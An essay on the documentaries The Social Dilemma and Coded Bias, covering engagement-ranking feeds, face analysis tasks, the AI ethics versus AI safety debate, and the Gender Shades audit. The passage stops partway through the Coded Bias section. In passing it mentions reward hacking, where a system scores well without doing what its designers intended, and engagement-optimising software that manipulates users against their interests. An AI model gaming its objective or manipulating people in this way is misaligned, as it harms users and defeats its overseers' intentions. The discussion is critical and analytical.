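# The Social Dilemma, Coded Bias and the Argument over Present and Future AI Harm

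## The films, their makers and the technology they show

*The Social Dilemma* and *Coded Bias* are American documentaries about artificial intelligence (AI) in everyday use. Both premiered in January 2020 at the Sundance Film Festival in Utah. Jeff Orlowski's *The Social Dilemma* is about the software that chooses what people see on social media. Shalini Kantayya's *Coded Bias* starts with software that analyses faces and goes on to programs that help decide who gets a loan or a job interview. Both directors treat AI as a cause of present harm, meaning damage that systems in use are already doing to identifiable people or institutions. The people who speak in the films have since divided. Some now campaign about the most powerful AI models and the chance of catastrophe, while others think talk of catastrophe diverts attention from the people AI is hurting today.

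### The Social Dilemma

Before *The Social Dilemma*, Orlowski made two films about climate change, *Chasing Ice* (2012), on retreating glaciers, and *Chasing Coral* (2017), on dying reefs. In the *FAQ* for *The Social Dilemma*, his team draws a parallel between technology platforms and the fossil fuel industry. He shot the film in 2018 and 2019 with the production company Exposure Labs, showed it at Sundance on 26 January 2020, and revised it that March and April to cover the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Netflix released it on 9 September 2020.

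The film runs 94 minutes. Interviews alternate with a scripted drama about a family whose teenage son and daughter, Ben and Isla, cannot leave their phones alone. Vincent Kartheiser plays the AI behind Ben's phone, which the film depicts as men in a control room who test notifications and videos on a digital double of the boy. Orlowski's team meant the double to represent the mass of data that platforms hold on each user.

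*The Social Dilemma*'s website lists 21 interviewees, eleven of them as former staff of technology companies such as Google, Facebook and Twitter. A twelfth, Randima Fernando, had been a product manager at the chip maker Nvidia. The central figure is Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns to change how companies design their products. Aza Raskin, another co-founder, invented infinite scroll, which lets users keep scrolling without reaching the end of a page. Other interviewees include the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, the addiction doctor Anna Lembke and Shoshana Zuboff, the Harvard professor who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism" for the business of collecting and selling behavioural data. The filmmakers chose insiders because they wanted the causes of the problem "as told by the people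 who contributed to its creation", though they added that nobody should rely on those people to solve it.

### Coded Bias

Kantayya produced *Coded Bias* through 7th Empire Media, and it premiered in Sundance's U.S. Documentary Competition. The pandemic then disrupted its release. South by Southwest, which had booked the film, cancelled its 2020 festival. After a small release on 11 November 2020, the film opened across North America on 18 November in virtual cinemas, which sell tickets to online screenings. PBS, the American public broadcaster, showed it on 22 March 2021, and Netflix added it on 5 April.

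Kantayya follows a real person, Joy Buolamwini, rather than a fictional family. Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, found that a piece of face software could not detect her until she put on a white mask. She went on to test commercial products, founded a campaign group called the Algorithmic Justice League and testified before Congress. The film also features researchers, writers and campaigners. Its website gives biographies of eight speakers, among them Safiya Umoja Noble, who wrote a book on racism in search engines, the human rights lawyer Ravi Naik, and Silkie Carlo, whose organisation Big Brother Watch monitors British police trials of face recognition. Two younger researchers, Deborah Raji and Timnit Gebru, also appear. A few of the speakers had once written software for a living (Meredith Broussard did so at AT&T Bell Labs), but they speak as outside critics rather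 than as insiders who regret their work.

Most of the experts in *Coded Bias* are women, and many are women of colour. Kantayya told the Women's Media Center that such people were leading the fight for ethics in AI. When someone at the premiere asked whether the near absence of men was intentional, she answered, "I couldn't find any qualified men," Dana Kendall reports in *Now Streaming*.

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil appears in both films, but their main casts otherwise barely overlap. Her book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) describes how scoring algorithms determine people's chances in life, and Kantayya had read it before she came across Buolamwini's work. The Sundance Institute's festival programme notes show different levels of alarm about the films' subjects. The note on *The Social Dilemma* describes hidden AI as putting civilisation on a path "toward self-destruction", while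 the one on *Coded Bias* focuses on civil rights and the need for legislation.

Reviewers soon grouped the films together. Prism (2020), an American news outlet, listed *Coded Bias* with *The Social Dilemma* and *The Great Hack* (2019), a Netflix documentary about Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data for political campaigns. Kantayya returned to Sundance in 2022 with *TikTok, Boom.*, about the video app and its recommendations. In *Can't Look Away* (2025), Matthew O'Neill and Perri Peltz follow lawyers for parents who link their children's deaths to social media.

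### How a recommender system fills a feed

A recommender system is software that predicts what each user will respond to and orders posts or videos accordingly. A social network can work without one by showing users what the people they follow post or share, newest first, as Twitter did almost exclusively until 2016. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes how platforms have since moved towards feeds that depend more on predictions about the user than on the user's list of friends. TikTok's "For You" page has gone furthest in this direction.

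A later Knight First Amendment Institute paper, which compares five large platforms, breaks the work into stages. The system first gathers candidates from a pool that may hold hundreds or hundreds of thousands of items. On X (formerly Twitter), about half the candidates come from sources the user follows. The system then scores each candidate. Finally, it assembles the feed mostly in order of score, makes adjustments so that one account does not fill the screen, and adds advertisements.

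The prediction enters at the scoring stage. In simplified form:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(reshare) + …

Each P is the estimated probability that this user, on seeing this post, will take that action, and each weight w reflects how much the company values the action. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a comment has a weight of 10, and nothing else counts. A holiday photograph with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment scores 0.3. A political post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a comment scores 0.6, so it appears higher in the feed.

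Such formulas predict engagement, which means measured user activity such as clicks, watch time, shares and return visits. Companies have wider aims, above all revenue, but Narayanan points out that these aims do not help them choose which post to show one person at a given moment, whereas they can immediately record how the user responds to each post. The choice of measure affects what spreads. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, sexualised thumbnails spread as a result, and the company switched to expected watch time. Facebook uses a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments.

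Engagement prediction may be only a small part of a platform's code, since engineers add many other rules around it. But in January 2026 X published code for its feed, and according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, its engineers had removed every hand-built ranking feature. A model derived from Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, now uses each user's history to estimate how likely that user is to engage with a post.

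Netflix, which carried both films, also runs a recommender system. Orlowski's team responds in its FAQ that Netflix has less reason to hook subscribers because they pay the same whether they watch for ten hours a day or one hour a week. This does set Netflix apart from companies funded by advertising, but it still has a reason to keep subscribers watching, because those who stop may also stop paying.

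### Four things software does with a face

Arguments about *Coded Bias* easily go wrong because people use "face recognition" for several tasks that work and fail in different ways. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), a primer for non-specialists, separates these tasks roughly as follows.

| Task | What the software does | Example | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
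| Face detection | Finds whether and where an image contains a face | Counting customers in a shop | Misses a face, or marks an object as one |
| Gender classification | Labels a face male or female without identifying the person | Estimating who shops in a store, for marketing | Gives the wrong label |
| One-to-one verification | Compares two images to check that they show the same person | Unlocking a phone | Locks out the owner, or lets in a stranger |
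| One-to-many identification | Compares one image with a stored gallery to find a name | Searching police mugshots | Misses the right person, or picks out the wrong one |

Only verification and identification are face recognition in the strict sense. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how they work. The software turns each photograph into a list of numbers that captures features of identity. It then compares two lists, produces a similarity score, and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives, in which the software matches two different people, but more false negatives, in which it fails to match two pictures of the same person. Gender classification puts a single image in a category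 without comparing it to another.

The consequences of a mistake depend on the task. If a phone fails to recognize its owner, that is a nuisance that a second try usually fixes. Grother said in NIST's announcement of the study that a false positive in a one-to-many search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny. Investigators sometimes set the threshold to zero, which makes the system return a fixed number of candidates, such as 50, even if the person they are looking for is not in the gallery. The outcome then depends on the officer who reviews the list.

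Several of these tasks appear in *Coded Bias*. The white mask story concerns face detection, while Buolamwini's best-known study, *Gender Shades*, measured gender classification. The police trials that Carlo monitors use one-to-many identification. Sundance's programme note confused these tasks when it credited Buolamwini with discovering that most face recognition software "does not accurately identify" darker-skinned faces and women's faces. Grother and colleagues complained of the same mistake in the wider debate, where critics had widely cited two studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which neither study had tested. The terminology adds to the confusion, because Buolamwini and her co-authors use "facial recognition technologies" to cover the whole group, including detection and classification. A result for one task does not establish a result for another,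 but NIST tested face recognition directly and found differences between groups there too.

### AI ethics and AI safety

The dispute over the films' subject is largely between two research and advocacy communities. The AI ethics community focuses mainly on discrimination, surveillance, labour and corporate power. The AI safety community focuses mainly on loss of control, misuse and catastrophe from advanced AI, including existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

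AI safety began with philosophical writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom argued in works from 2008 and 2014 that machines more intelligent than people could bring about such a collapse. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the worry into an engineering agenda. One of its five problems is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, strongly influenced the field's priorities.

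AI ethics grew out of the social study of technology, critical theory and applied ethics. Its researchers tend to trace a system's failures to the history and institutions behind it, whereas a safety researcher might look for a badly specified objective. One of their main tools is the audit, in which outsiders measure a deployed system's errors, often by demographic group. *Gender Shades* is an example. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) names two conferences where the community gathers: AIES, on AI, ethics and society, and FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency.

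*Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, published in January 2020, the same month the films premiered, reports hostility between the two sides. Researchers who worked on existing systems called long-term concerns overblown and a distraction from real problems, and some who worked on future systems held that the problems they studied dwarfed any near-term ones.

Roytburg and Miller later studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that about 83 per cent of co-authorship links joined people from the same community. Co-authorship understates the overlap between the communities, though. The two researchers sorted papers with the help of keyword lists, and among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had published work that matched both lists.

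## The Social Dilemma: the case that feeds already overpower their users

Near the start of *The Social Dilemma*, Tristan Harris rehearses a talk. He lists complaints about technology companies, such as stolen data, addiction, fake news and hacked elections, and asks whether they share one underlying cause. Orlowski's answer is the way the companies make money. Advertisers pay for attention, so companies train software to capture more of it. The software learns what each user finds hard to resist, which leads to compulsive use, unhappy teenagers, falsehood and political division.

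### From advertising to damage

In an unofficial transcript of the film at Scraps from the Loft (2020), Raskin makes the familiar point that advertisers pay for the services people use for free, so advertisers are the customers and users are what they buy. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who wrote a book urging people to delete their social media accounts, thinks the product is a slight, gradual change in how people act and think, and that the usual talk of selling attention is too simple. Zuboff says that companies sell certainty, meaning reliable predictions of who will respond to an advertisement, and that they need vast amounts of data to make these predictions.

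Lanier's claim requires the advertisements, or the feed around them, to change people. This is much stronger than the claim that advertisers pay for attention, which hardly anyone disputes, and the film offers little evidence of how much people are changed. Zuboff points to Facebook's experiments on voting. VentureBeat describes a 2012 study by Facebook and the University of California, which estimated that a single message on the day of the 2010 congressional elections brought roughly 340,000 extra people to the polls. That is a large effect on behaviour in absolute terms, but an election-day message is quite different from the "subliminal cues" Zuboff describes.

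Harris then says that many technology companies share three goals. The engagement goal is to keep people scrolling, the growth goal is to bring them back and have them invite their friends, and the advertising goal is to earn as much as possible while that happens. Tim Kendall, formerly Facebook's director of monetization, remembers colleagues imagining that Mark Zuckerberg had dials he could turn for more users in Korea or slightly more advertisements. Chamath Palihapitiya, who led growth at Facebook, says his team's biggest discovery was that a new user should reach seven friends within ten days. Such teams constantly ran A/B tests, showing different versions of a feature to different groups of users and comparing what the groups did. Machine learning automates much of this work. Jeff Seibert, once head of consumer product at Twitter, says engineers give the computer a "goal state" and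 the computer learns how to reach it, getting slightly better each day at picking posts that keep people on the platform longer.

To show that feeds overpower their users, Orlowski needs evidence that the methods work against users' own wishes, and much of his evidence is confession. Kendall could not put his phone down at home, even though he knew how the product worked. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, says the founders consciously exploited a vulnerability in human psychology. Joe Toscano, who used to work at Google, explains that pulling down to refresh a feed brings rewards at unpredictable intervals, and Harris compares this to a slot machine. Seibert asks why an e-mail announcing that a friend has tagged you in a photograph does not include the photograph.

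These are examples of human design, though, and a feed in date order could use all of them. Evidence about the ranking software comes mainly from Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on YouTube's recommendations. He says the system looks for a few powerful "rabbit holes", finds the one closest to a viewer's interests and recommends it repeatedly. A month after the Netflix release, Kantrowitz (2020), in *‘Social Dilemma’ Star Tristan Harris Responds to Criticisms of the Film*, put it to Harris that conspiracy theories also spread on WhatsApp, which at the time carried no advertisements and had no algorithm choosing what people saw. Harris replied that WhatsApp belongs to a company that depends on engagement, and that read receipts and similar features draw people back to it. That may be so, but ranking cannot fully explain the spread of falsehoods if people also pass them on where no software ranks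 them.

The evidence for these harms varies widely in quality. Lembke calls social media a drug because it works on the brain's dopamine reward pathway. Haidt argues from timing, saying that American hospital admissions for self-harm were stable until about 2010 and then rose by 62 per cent among older teenage girls and 189 per cent among preteen girls. Suicide rates in the same two groups rose by 70 and 151 per cent compared with the first decade of the century. He concludes that the pattern "points to social media", because these girls were the first to join it in middle school. The timing is a good reason to investigate, but other things also changed in those years.

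The film's more direct witness on falsehood is Renée DiResta, a disinformation researcher. She describes Facebook suggesting groups about Pizzagate, a false story about child trafficking at a pizza restaurant, to people who had never searched for it. Her account indicates that the software played a part, but not how many members would have found the groups anyway. Cynthia Wong, formerly of Human Rights Watch, speaks about Myanmar, where the military used Facebook to help incite violence against the Rohingya, some 700,000 of whom fled the country. There the platform amplified people who already meant harm. Facebook responded that the film "buries the substance in sensationalism" (Barnet and Bossio, 2020, *Netflix’s The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media*). Researchers have since run experiments on feeds to test claims like the film's.

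### One feed, two objectives

Cathy O'Neil tells Orlowski that engineers optimise algorithms for "some definition of success", which in a commercial company usually means profit. An invented example shows how much can depend on that definition. Suppose a recommender system must rank three posts for one user. For each post, it has estimated how likely she is to click on it, how likely she is to share it, and how likely she is, if she clicks, to say the next day that she was glad she did.

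| Invented post | Click | Share | Glad the next day, if she clicks | Engagement score | Approval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vlogger's attack on the other party | 30% | 6% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| A friend's news about a new job | 20% | 1% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| A guide to mending a bicycle | 10% | 2% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The engagement score treats one share as worth five clicks:

engagement = P(click) + 5 × P(share)

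The attack scores 0.30 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.60 and goes to the top of the feed, with the friend's news second and the bicycle guide last. Now let the engineers aim for later approval instead:

approval = P(click) × P(glad the next day, given a click)

The attack falls to the bottom, at 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. The friend's news comes first and the bicycle guide second.

Nobody in this example wanted the user to watch political abuse. The engineers changed only the quantity they were maximising, while the posts and the predictions of what she would do stayed the same. Seibert can therefore believe both that the system produced the consequences and that nobody intended them.

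This result depends on the numbers chosen. If the user had been glad of the attack 60 per cent of the time, it would have scored 0.18 for approval and topped both lists. The case against engagement therefore depends on how often people click on things they later wish they had skipped, which needs to be measured in real feeds. Approval is also harder to use, because a company would have to ask people about their regrets, and many would not answer. It doesn't guarantee truth either, because a user may be delighted with a false story that flatters her side. O'Neil makes a related point when she says that Google has no proxy for truth "better than a click".

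### Ben, Isla and the men in the control room

John Horgan recounts the scripted drama in Scientific American's *Big Tech, Out-of-Control Capitalism and the End of Civilization*. Isla, who is 11, sinks into depression after a casual remark online about her ears. Her older sister Cassandra has no phone. When their mother locks the family's phones in a timed safe so that they can talk over dinner, Isla smashes the safe open and cracks the screen of her brother Ben's phone. Their mother offers Ben a new screen if he can go a week without using the phone.

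The three men who stand for the AI, one for each of Harris's goals, notice that Ben has gone quiet and switch to what they call "resurrection mode". They compare him with 13,694 people in his region who behave just like him. Videos from a fictional political movement, the Extreme Center, would have a 62.3 per cent chance of engaging him in the long term, but the men choose a notification about his former girlfriend and her new friend, which has a 92.3 per cent chance of bringing him back. He returns, and they then show him the political videos. He stops going to soccer practice and ends up at a rally, where the police detain him and Cassandra, who has come to find him. Meanwhile the men auction his attention, once to a brand of hair wax for 3.262 cents and later to a weapons manufacturer for 4.35 cents.

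Much of this is right. Ranking systems do compare users with similar users and learn from what worked last time. The scenes also show that the three goals can conflict. When Ben seems about to stop scrolling, the men show him fewer advertisements, giving up a little revenue now to keep him for longer. The scenes make it easy to see how software could harm a boy while doing exactly what its makers asked.

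But the men also talk, scheme and celebrate. In *‘The Social Dilemma’ Is a Half-Missed Opportunity*, Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, calls this perhaps the worst choice in the film. Raicu observes that the experts keep explaining that algorithms can do terrible things without ill intent, while the drama shows ill intent. At one point the growth man asks the others whether they ever wonder if the feed is good for Ben, and they answer no. The exchange implies that the software could consider Ben's welfare and chooses not to, but the engagement formula above has no term for his welfare.

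The control room also misleads viewers about who is in charge. Justin Rosenstein, who helped create Facebook's like button, says in the film that even "an AI" is a metaphor for many programs running on rooms full of computers. The people who choose the goals and set the weights never appear in the control room. Elizabeth Pankova complained in The New Republic that the film's only villain is fictional, and the drama does make the software seem malicious while taking responsibility away from the executives.

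A third distortion is that the men devote themselves to Ben, following his week, discussing his old relationships and making plans for him. A real recommender system applies the same procedure to millions of people and learns from all of them together. Its effect may be small for any one person but still matter across a population. Raskin uses a better image elsewhere in the film when he says the platforms tilt the floor of human behaviour, so that fewer people walk uphill even though anyone still can.

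Harris partly defended the scenes to Kantrowitz. Two technology journalists, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, had compared the film's view of the industry to a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal. Harris called that a misrepresentation, since the insiders describe a "digital Frankenstein" that nobody fully understands. He also thought the three characters were close to the truth about company goals. He said Facebook's growth team had built software to suggest new friends, and that such systems favour the people most likely to keep a user coming back. When Kantrowitz pressed him on the contradiction between systems nobody understands and three men who plainly know what they are doing, Harris said "I think that's a fair critique". He understood that the script was meant to show amoral algorithms maximising their own goals, and said the filmmakers had creative control. But according to the Center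 for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action*, he and the Center began working with Orlowski in 2018 on a docudrama that would reveal the "invisible forces" behind social media.

John Naughton, a columnist for the Guardian, gave the drama its best defence. He argued that critics of an industry that experiments on its users have to explain the experiment to people constantly distracted by their phones, and that a fictional story helps them do it. The filmmakers make a similar point in the FAQ for The Social Dilemma, writing that they wanted to bring the algorithms to life. This is a good argument for including a drama, since few viewers would sit through a lecture on objective functions, but a weaker one for the drama Orlowski made. He could have removed the villain and shown Ben's double being tested by a machine with no face and no opinion of him, without weakening the scenes much.

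### From present damage to the end of civilisation

The speakers in The Social Dilemma warn about present harm, but they also treat the feeds of 2020 as the beginning of something far worse. Harris says that when people hear about AI ruining the world, they picture the Terminator or killer drones and miss that AI "already runs today's world right now". Raicu counts the need to focus on existing harms rather than futuristic ones among the interviewees' messages.

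Harris makes this case most clearly in a talk on stage. He says that technology overwhelms human weaknesses at a "much earlier moment" than the one everyone was watching for, when it would overwhelm human strengths. He mentions the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people. Harris puts the overwhelming of human weaknesses at the root of addiction, polarization, radicalization and much else, and in the film he concludes that it is "checkmate on humanity".

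Harris did not say those words together on stage. In *Humane*, the talk from which the film takes this scene, he says "checkmate" much later, after passages on software that infers personality from mouse movements and on AI-generated faces. He told Kantrowitz that the line had been about deepfakes, and he accepted that the film might have needed more context. Raicu calls the edit misleading. The talk itself supports Orlowski's edit more than either of their comments does. Just before "checkmate", Harris says that technology need only overwhelm people's weaknesses, and he repeats the point just afterwards. The edit therefore preserved his thesis but changed its timing. On stage he was partly describing a future danger, in which artificial faces would whisper whatever a person found most trustworthy, whereas the film applies the same words to software that people were already using.

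Later Harris himself asks how watching one more video on a phone could be an existential threat. He answers that the threat is technology's ability "to bring out the worst in society", and that this worst is what endangers us. If technology spreads outrage, loneliness and distrust, he says, society loses the ability to heal itself. He also says that his industry has created tools to erode the fabric of society everywhere at once. Orlowski cuts between Ben's rally and news footage of real unrest, which makes the boy's feed and the unrest look like parts of one process.

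The predictions become starker towards the end. Asked what worries him most, Kendall says that in the shortest term it is civil war. Lanier says that if the status quo continues for another twenty years, we will probably destroy our civilisation "through willful ignorance", fail on climate change, degrade democracy and ruin the world economy, and "we probably, um, don't survive". He adds that he views the threat as existential. A line from the inventor Buckminster Fuller about utopia or oblivion then appears on screen. In WBUR's *'The Social Dilemma' Director Says The Internet Is Undermining Democracy*, Orlowski recalls that he doubted Kendall's fear at first, but found as he edited the film that he could picture society taking that path.

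Lanier is talking about existential risk in the full sense of the term. Harris usually means something narrower, and he told Kantrowitz that the danger was to democracy and a functioning society. In his stage talk, Harris links the two by arguing that problems such as climate change are growing while feeds reduce people's capacity to think critically and agree on what to do. In this account, social media would kill people only indirectly, by disabling the institutions that might otherwise prevent a catastrophe.

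The argument is coherent, but it depends on feeds being a major cause of the loss of agreement and on that loss continuing to get worse, and the film establishes neither. An unnamed man at a conference on technology and competition law objects to Harris that newspapers, the printing press and television also brought new levels of influence. Harris replies that something is "distinctly new" this time. Randima Fernando supports him by pointing out that computer processing power has grown about a trillionfold since the 1960s while human brains have not changed. But that comparison does not show how much more persuasive computers have become, if at all, and people may learn to discount what a feed shows them. "Civil war" and "don't survive" are best read as the fears of well-placed people, since nobody in the film calculates how likely either outcome is.

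The people on screen state the civilisational reading outright, so it did not originate with reviewers or festival publicists. It is also close to Harris's later work on AI. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he called the software behind social media a "narrow misaligned AI", meaning a limited system that pursues an objective that conflicts with what people want.

### Single causes, missing critics and repentant insiders

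Pranav Malhotra reviewed the film for Slate and objected that it presents technology as the sole cause of harm. The review, which also appeared as Portside's *The Social Dilemma Fails to Tackle the Real Issues in Tech*, accepts that recommendation algorithms contribute to polarization and misinformation. But on teenage distress, it cites the media scholar Sonia Livingstone, who points to economic inequality and climate change as further sources of anxiety. Writers on the left made the criticism more sharply. Tribune's *The Social Delusion* (2020) attributes growing polarization to the inequalities of capitalism, and Developing Economics (2020) accuses the film of leaving out capitalism.

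That last accusation goes too far. Near the end of the film, Rosenstein speaks at length about an economy in which a tree is worth more dead than alive, and says that human attention is now something to mine. Horgan took capitalism to be the film's ultimate culprit. Rosenstein also remarks that cable television has "this exact same problem" of selling attention to advertisers. When Kantrowitz asked about other causes, Harris readily named inequality, drug addiction and the long decline of shared public spaces, but he still called social media a dominant force in the spread of conspiracy thinking over the previous five years. His main evidence was an internal Facebook finding, leaked to the Wall Street Journal, that the company's own recommendations accounted for 64 per cent of the times people joined extremist groups. This is serious evidence about how people came to join, but it doesn't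 show how many would have joined by another route or how membership affected their beliefs.

The individual speakers are more careful than the film, whose structure suggests that many problems have a single cause. Orlowski opens it with Harris looking for the one source of a list of troubles, and his team's FAQ calls the social dilemma "a problem beneath all our other problems".

Malhotra also asks why the film passed over scholars who had criticised the industry for years, and names Safiya Noble, Sarah T. Roberts and Siva Vaidhyanathan. Noble does appear in *Coded Bias*. Orlowski told WBUR that former employees brought "credibility and validation". Harris told Kantrowitz that many researchers, especially Black researchers and women of colour, had long raised the alarm, but that insiders could explain how particular decisions led to harm. Raicu points out that the film does feature outside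 critics and researchers, including Zuboff, DiResta, the lawyer Rashida Richardson and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

In the transcript, however, Richardson has only three sentences and Ressa only five words. The film's choice of speakers also affects its argument. Malhotra thinks that inequality inside companies helps determine what they build, and that more diverse staff might have expected online abuse and responded to it faster. Harris comes close to this point when he describes fifty young white men in California making decisions for two billion people. The film uses his line to show how few people hold the power, without any discussion of what difference it would make if they were different people.

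Maria Farrell described the film's typical hero six months before Netflix released it. In "The Prodigal Techbro", an essay for The Conversationalist (2020), she compares technology executives who turn against their former employers to the prodigal son, who comes home to a feast while his hard-working brother gets nothing. She names Harris and Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor who also appears in the film. Farrell says she wishes such men well and is glad that McNamee testified to Congress. But she objects that they move straight from a well-paid job to moral authority without an honest account of whom they hurt, while activists who never took the money struggle for attention and funds. She sees a moral hazard in rewarding people who repent only after taking part.

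Malhotra applied the essay to *The Social Dilemma*, and some of it fits closely. Farrell writes that the prodigal wants to restore "the founders' purity of intent", and Raskin says in the film that Silicon Valley started with the idea of humane technology and lost sight of it. The essay fits less well where Farrell expects these men to prefer modest adjustments. Toscano proposes taxing companies on the data they hold, and Sandy Parakilas, a former Facebook manager, calls the promise of self-regulation a lie. Insiders also know things that outsiders can only infer. Parker's admission that the founders understood what they were doing would carry much less weight coming from someone who had never met them. This first-hand knowledge is the best case for Orlowski's use of insiders as witnesses, but it doesn't make them the best judges of what should happen next.

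Other critics objected to the film's own methods. Laura Alvarez Trigo, writing on the PopMeC research blog in 2021, found that it resembles the manipulation it condemns and presents a struggle between good and evil in which the evil side remains hard to identify. Pankova thought it relied on shock and emotional intensity. The Psychologist called it one-sided and asked why nobody mentioned beneficial tools such as PhotoDNA, which helps organisations find images of child sexual abuse. Kendall does say early on that platforms have reunited families and found organ donors, but the film soon moves on. Raicu notes that in the opening Orlowski strings together shots of interviewees hesitating when asked what the problem is, which makes experts with a great deal to say look as if they had no answer.

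One clip shows the difficulty. As Harris speaks about rumours during the pandemic, the film shows protesters in Hong Kong pulling down a "smart" lamp post because they feared surveillance. People online had passed off the same clip as the destruction of a 5G mast. After viewers asked about it, Orlowski's team said in the FAQ that they had deliberately chosen it as an example of misinformation. The spoken commentary never explains this, so viewers who did not recognise the lamp post could have believed the false version.

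Harris argued in defence that films have to compress and that a campaign against the platforms has to reach people where they are. A film also differs in kind from a personalised feed. Everyone who watches *The Social Dilemma* sees the same cut and can argue about it, which is how critics caught the "checkmate" edit, but outsiders have no common version of a feed to check. Lanier makes this point when he asks viewers to imagine a Wikipedia that showed each reader a different entry on behalf of whoever was paying. The difference between film and feed answers the charge of hypocrisy fairly well, but it does not excuse the edits.

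Pankova's last complaint is that the film leaves users to solve the problem. As the credits roll, the speakers advise people to turn off notifications, avoid recommended videos and follow people they disagree with. Raicu replies that this is self-defence for people waiting on regulators, and that Harris says plainly on screen that the platforms are responsible. The transcript supports her, since calls for regulation take up much of the final half-hour and Zuboff wants to outlaw the trade in behavioural predictions altogether. Still, it is odd that Harris uses the credits to recommend turning off all notifications, because he had mocked that advice in the talk that gave the film its "checkmate" line, comparing it to fighting climate change by banning straws.

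## Coded Bias: the case that automated decisions repeat discrimination

In *Coded Bias*, Shalini Kantayya makes the case for new laws by following Joy Buolamwini from a student art project at MIT to testifying before Congress. The film is about algorithmic bias, meaning systematically worse results from an automated system for some groups of people than for others. It argues that software learns from data in which some people barely appear, or which record old prejudices, and that companies sell it without independent tests. The software tends to be used first on people with little power to refuse, who often have no way to appeal when it gets them wrong. Buolamwini measured part of this herself, and did it well. For the rest, Kantayya relies on individual cases that prove different things.

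### A mask and a mirror

As a master's student, Buolamwini built the Aspire Mirror, which detected a person's face and laid an inspiring image, such as a lion or Serena Williams, over the reflection. She recalls in *Fighting the “coded gaze”* that its software detected her easily only when she wore a white mask. MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems* traces the discovery to a different project, an interactive art installation named Upbeat Walls, but describes the same kind of failure. Kantayya told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that during the making of the film, software detected her face but missed Buolamwini's beside it.

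The mask demonstration rules out a broken webcam as the explanation, because the camera, the room and the wearer stay the same and only the surface in front of the lens changes. But it involves one face and one program, which is too little to show how common the failure is or why it happens.

The film's explanation is the training data. A face detector learns from many example pictures, and it learns least about the kinds of face that rarely appear in them. Buolamwini (2019), in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony to a House of Representatives committee, reproduced IBM's figures for seven prominent collections of face photographs. Lighter-skinned people made up 64 to 95 per cent of each. Researchers use such collections to test software as well as to train it, so a program can score very well while failing on people who hardly appear in the test.

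The Berkeley Beacon's *‘Coded Bias’ latest screening from Bright Lights Film Series* quotes Buolamwini's line from the film, "The past dwells within our algorithms." Missing faces are only one way this happens. Her testimony also describes a hiring tool that Amazon developed from ten years of its own recruitment data, which ranked applicants lower if their CVs contained the word "women's". The tool had copied a pattern in past decisions, and more data of the same kind would only have reinforced it. More varied photographs may fix the mirror but would not fix the hiring tool. Kantayya moves between the two problems without separating them.

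She also holds the people who build the software responsible. The Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's campaign group, uses the term "coded gaze" for the priorities, preferences and sometimes prejudices of those with the power to shape technology. The film goes back to the Dartmouth computer scientists who founded the field in the 1950s, and Meredith Broussard says in Harvard Magazine's *Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that "a really small and homogeneous group of people" got to decide what counted as intelligence. This plausibly explains why nobody noticed the missing faces, but it is hard to test, and neither audit in the film tests it.

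### What Gender Shades measured

Buolamwini next submitted photographs of herself to commercial programs. Several found no face in them, and the others repeatedly got her gender wrong, according to the MIT Media Lab article. She could count these errors, and in *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three products that label faces as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

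Buolamwini and Gebru needed a new set of test faces because the existing ones had the same gaps as the training data. In IJB-A, a collection the US government had released specifically for its geographical diversity, only 4.4 per cent of the people were darker-skinned women. They gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Those parliaments had unusually high shares of women, and the portraits were public, with known names and fairly uniform poses. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The study counts types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

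The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that received the wrong label in the spring of 2017.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

IBM's product mislabelled more than a third of the darker-skinned women, while no product mislabelled more than 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men. The right-hand column shows how a company could have missed this. Microsoft could truthfully have advertised a product that was right about 94 per cent of the time. Splitting the results by sex alone, or by skin type alone, would also have understated the problem, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, who were 21 per cent of the faces but accounted for between 61 and 72 per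 cent of the mistakes.

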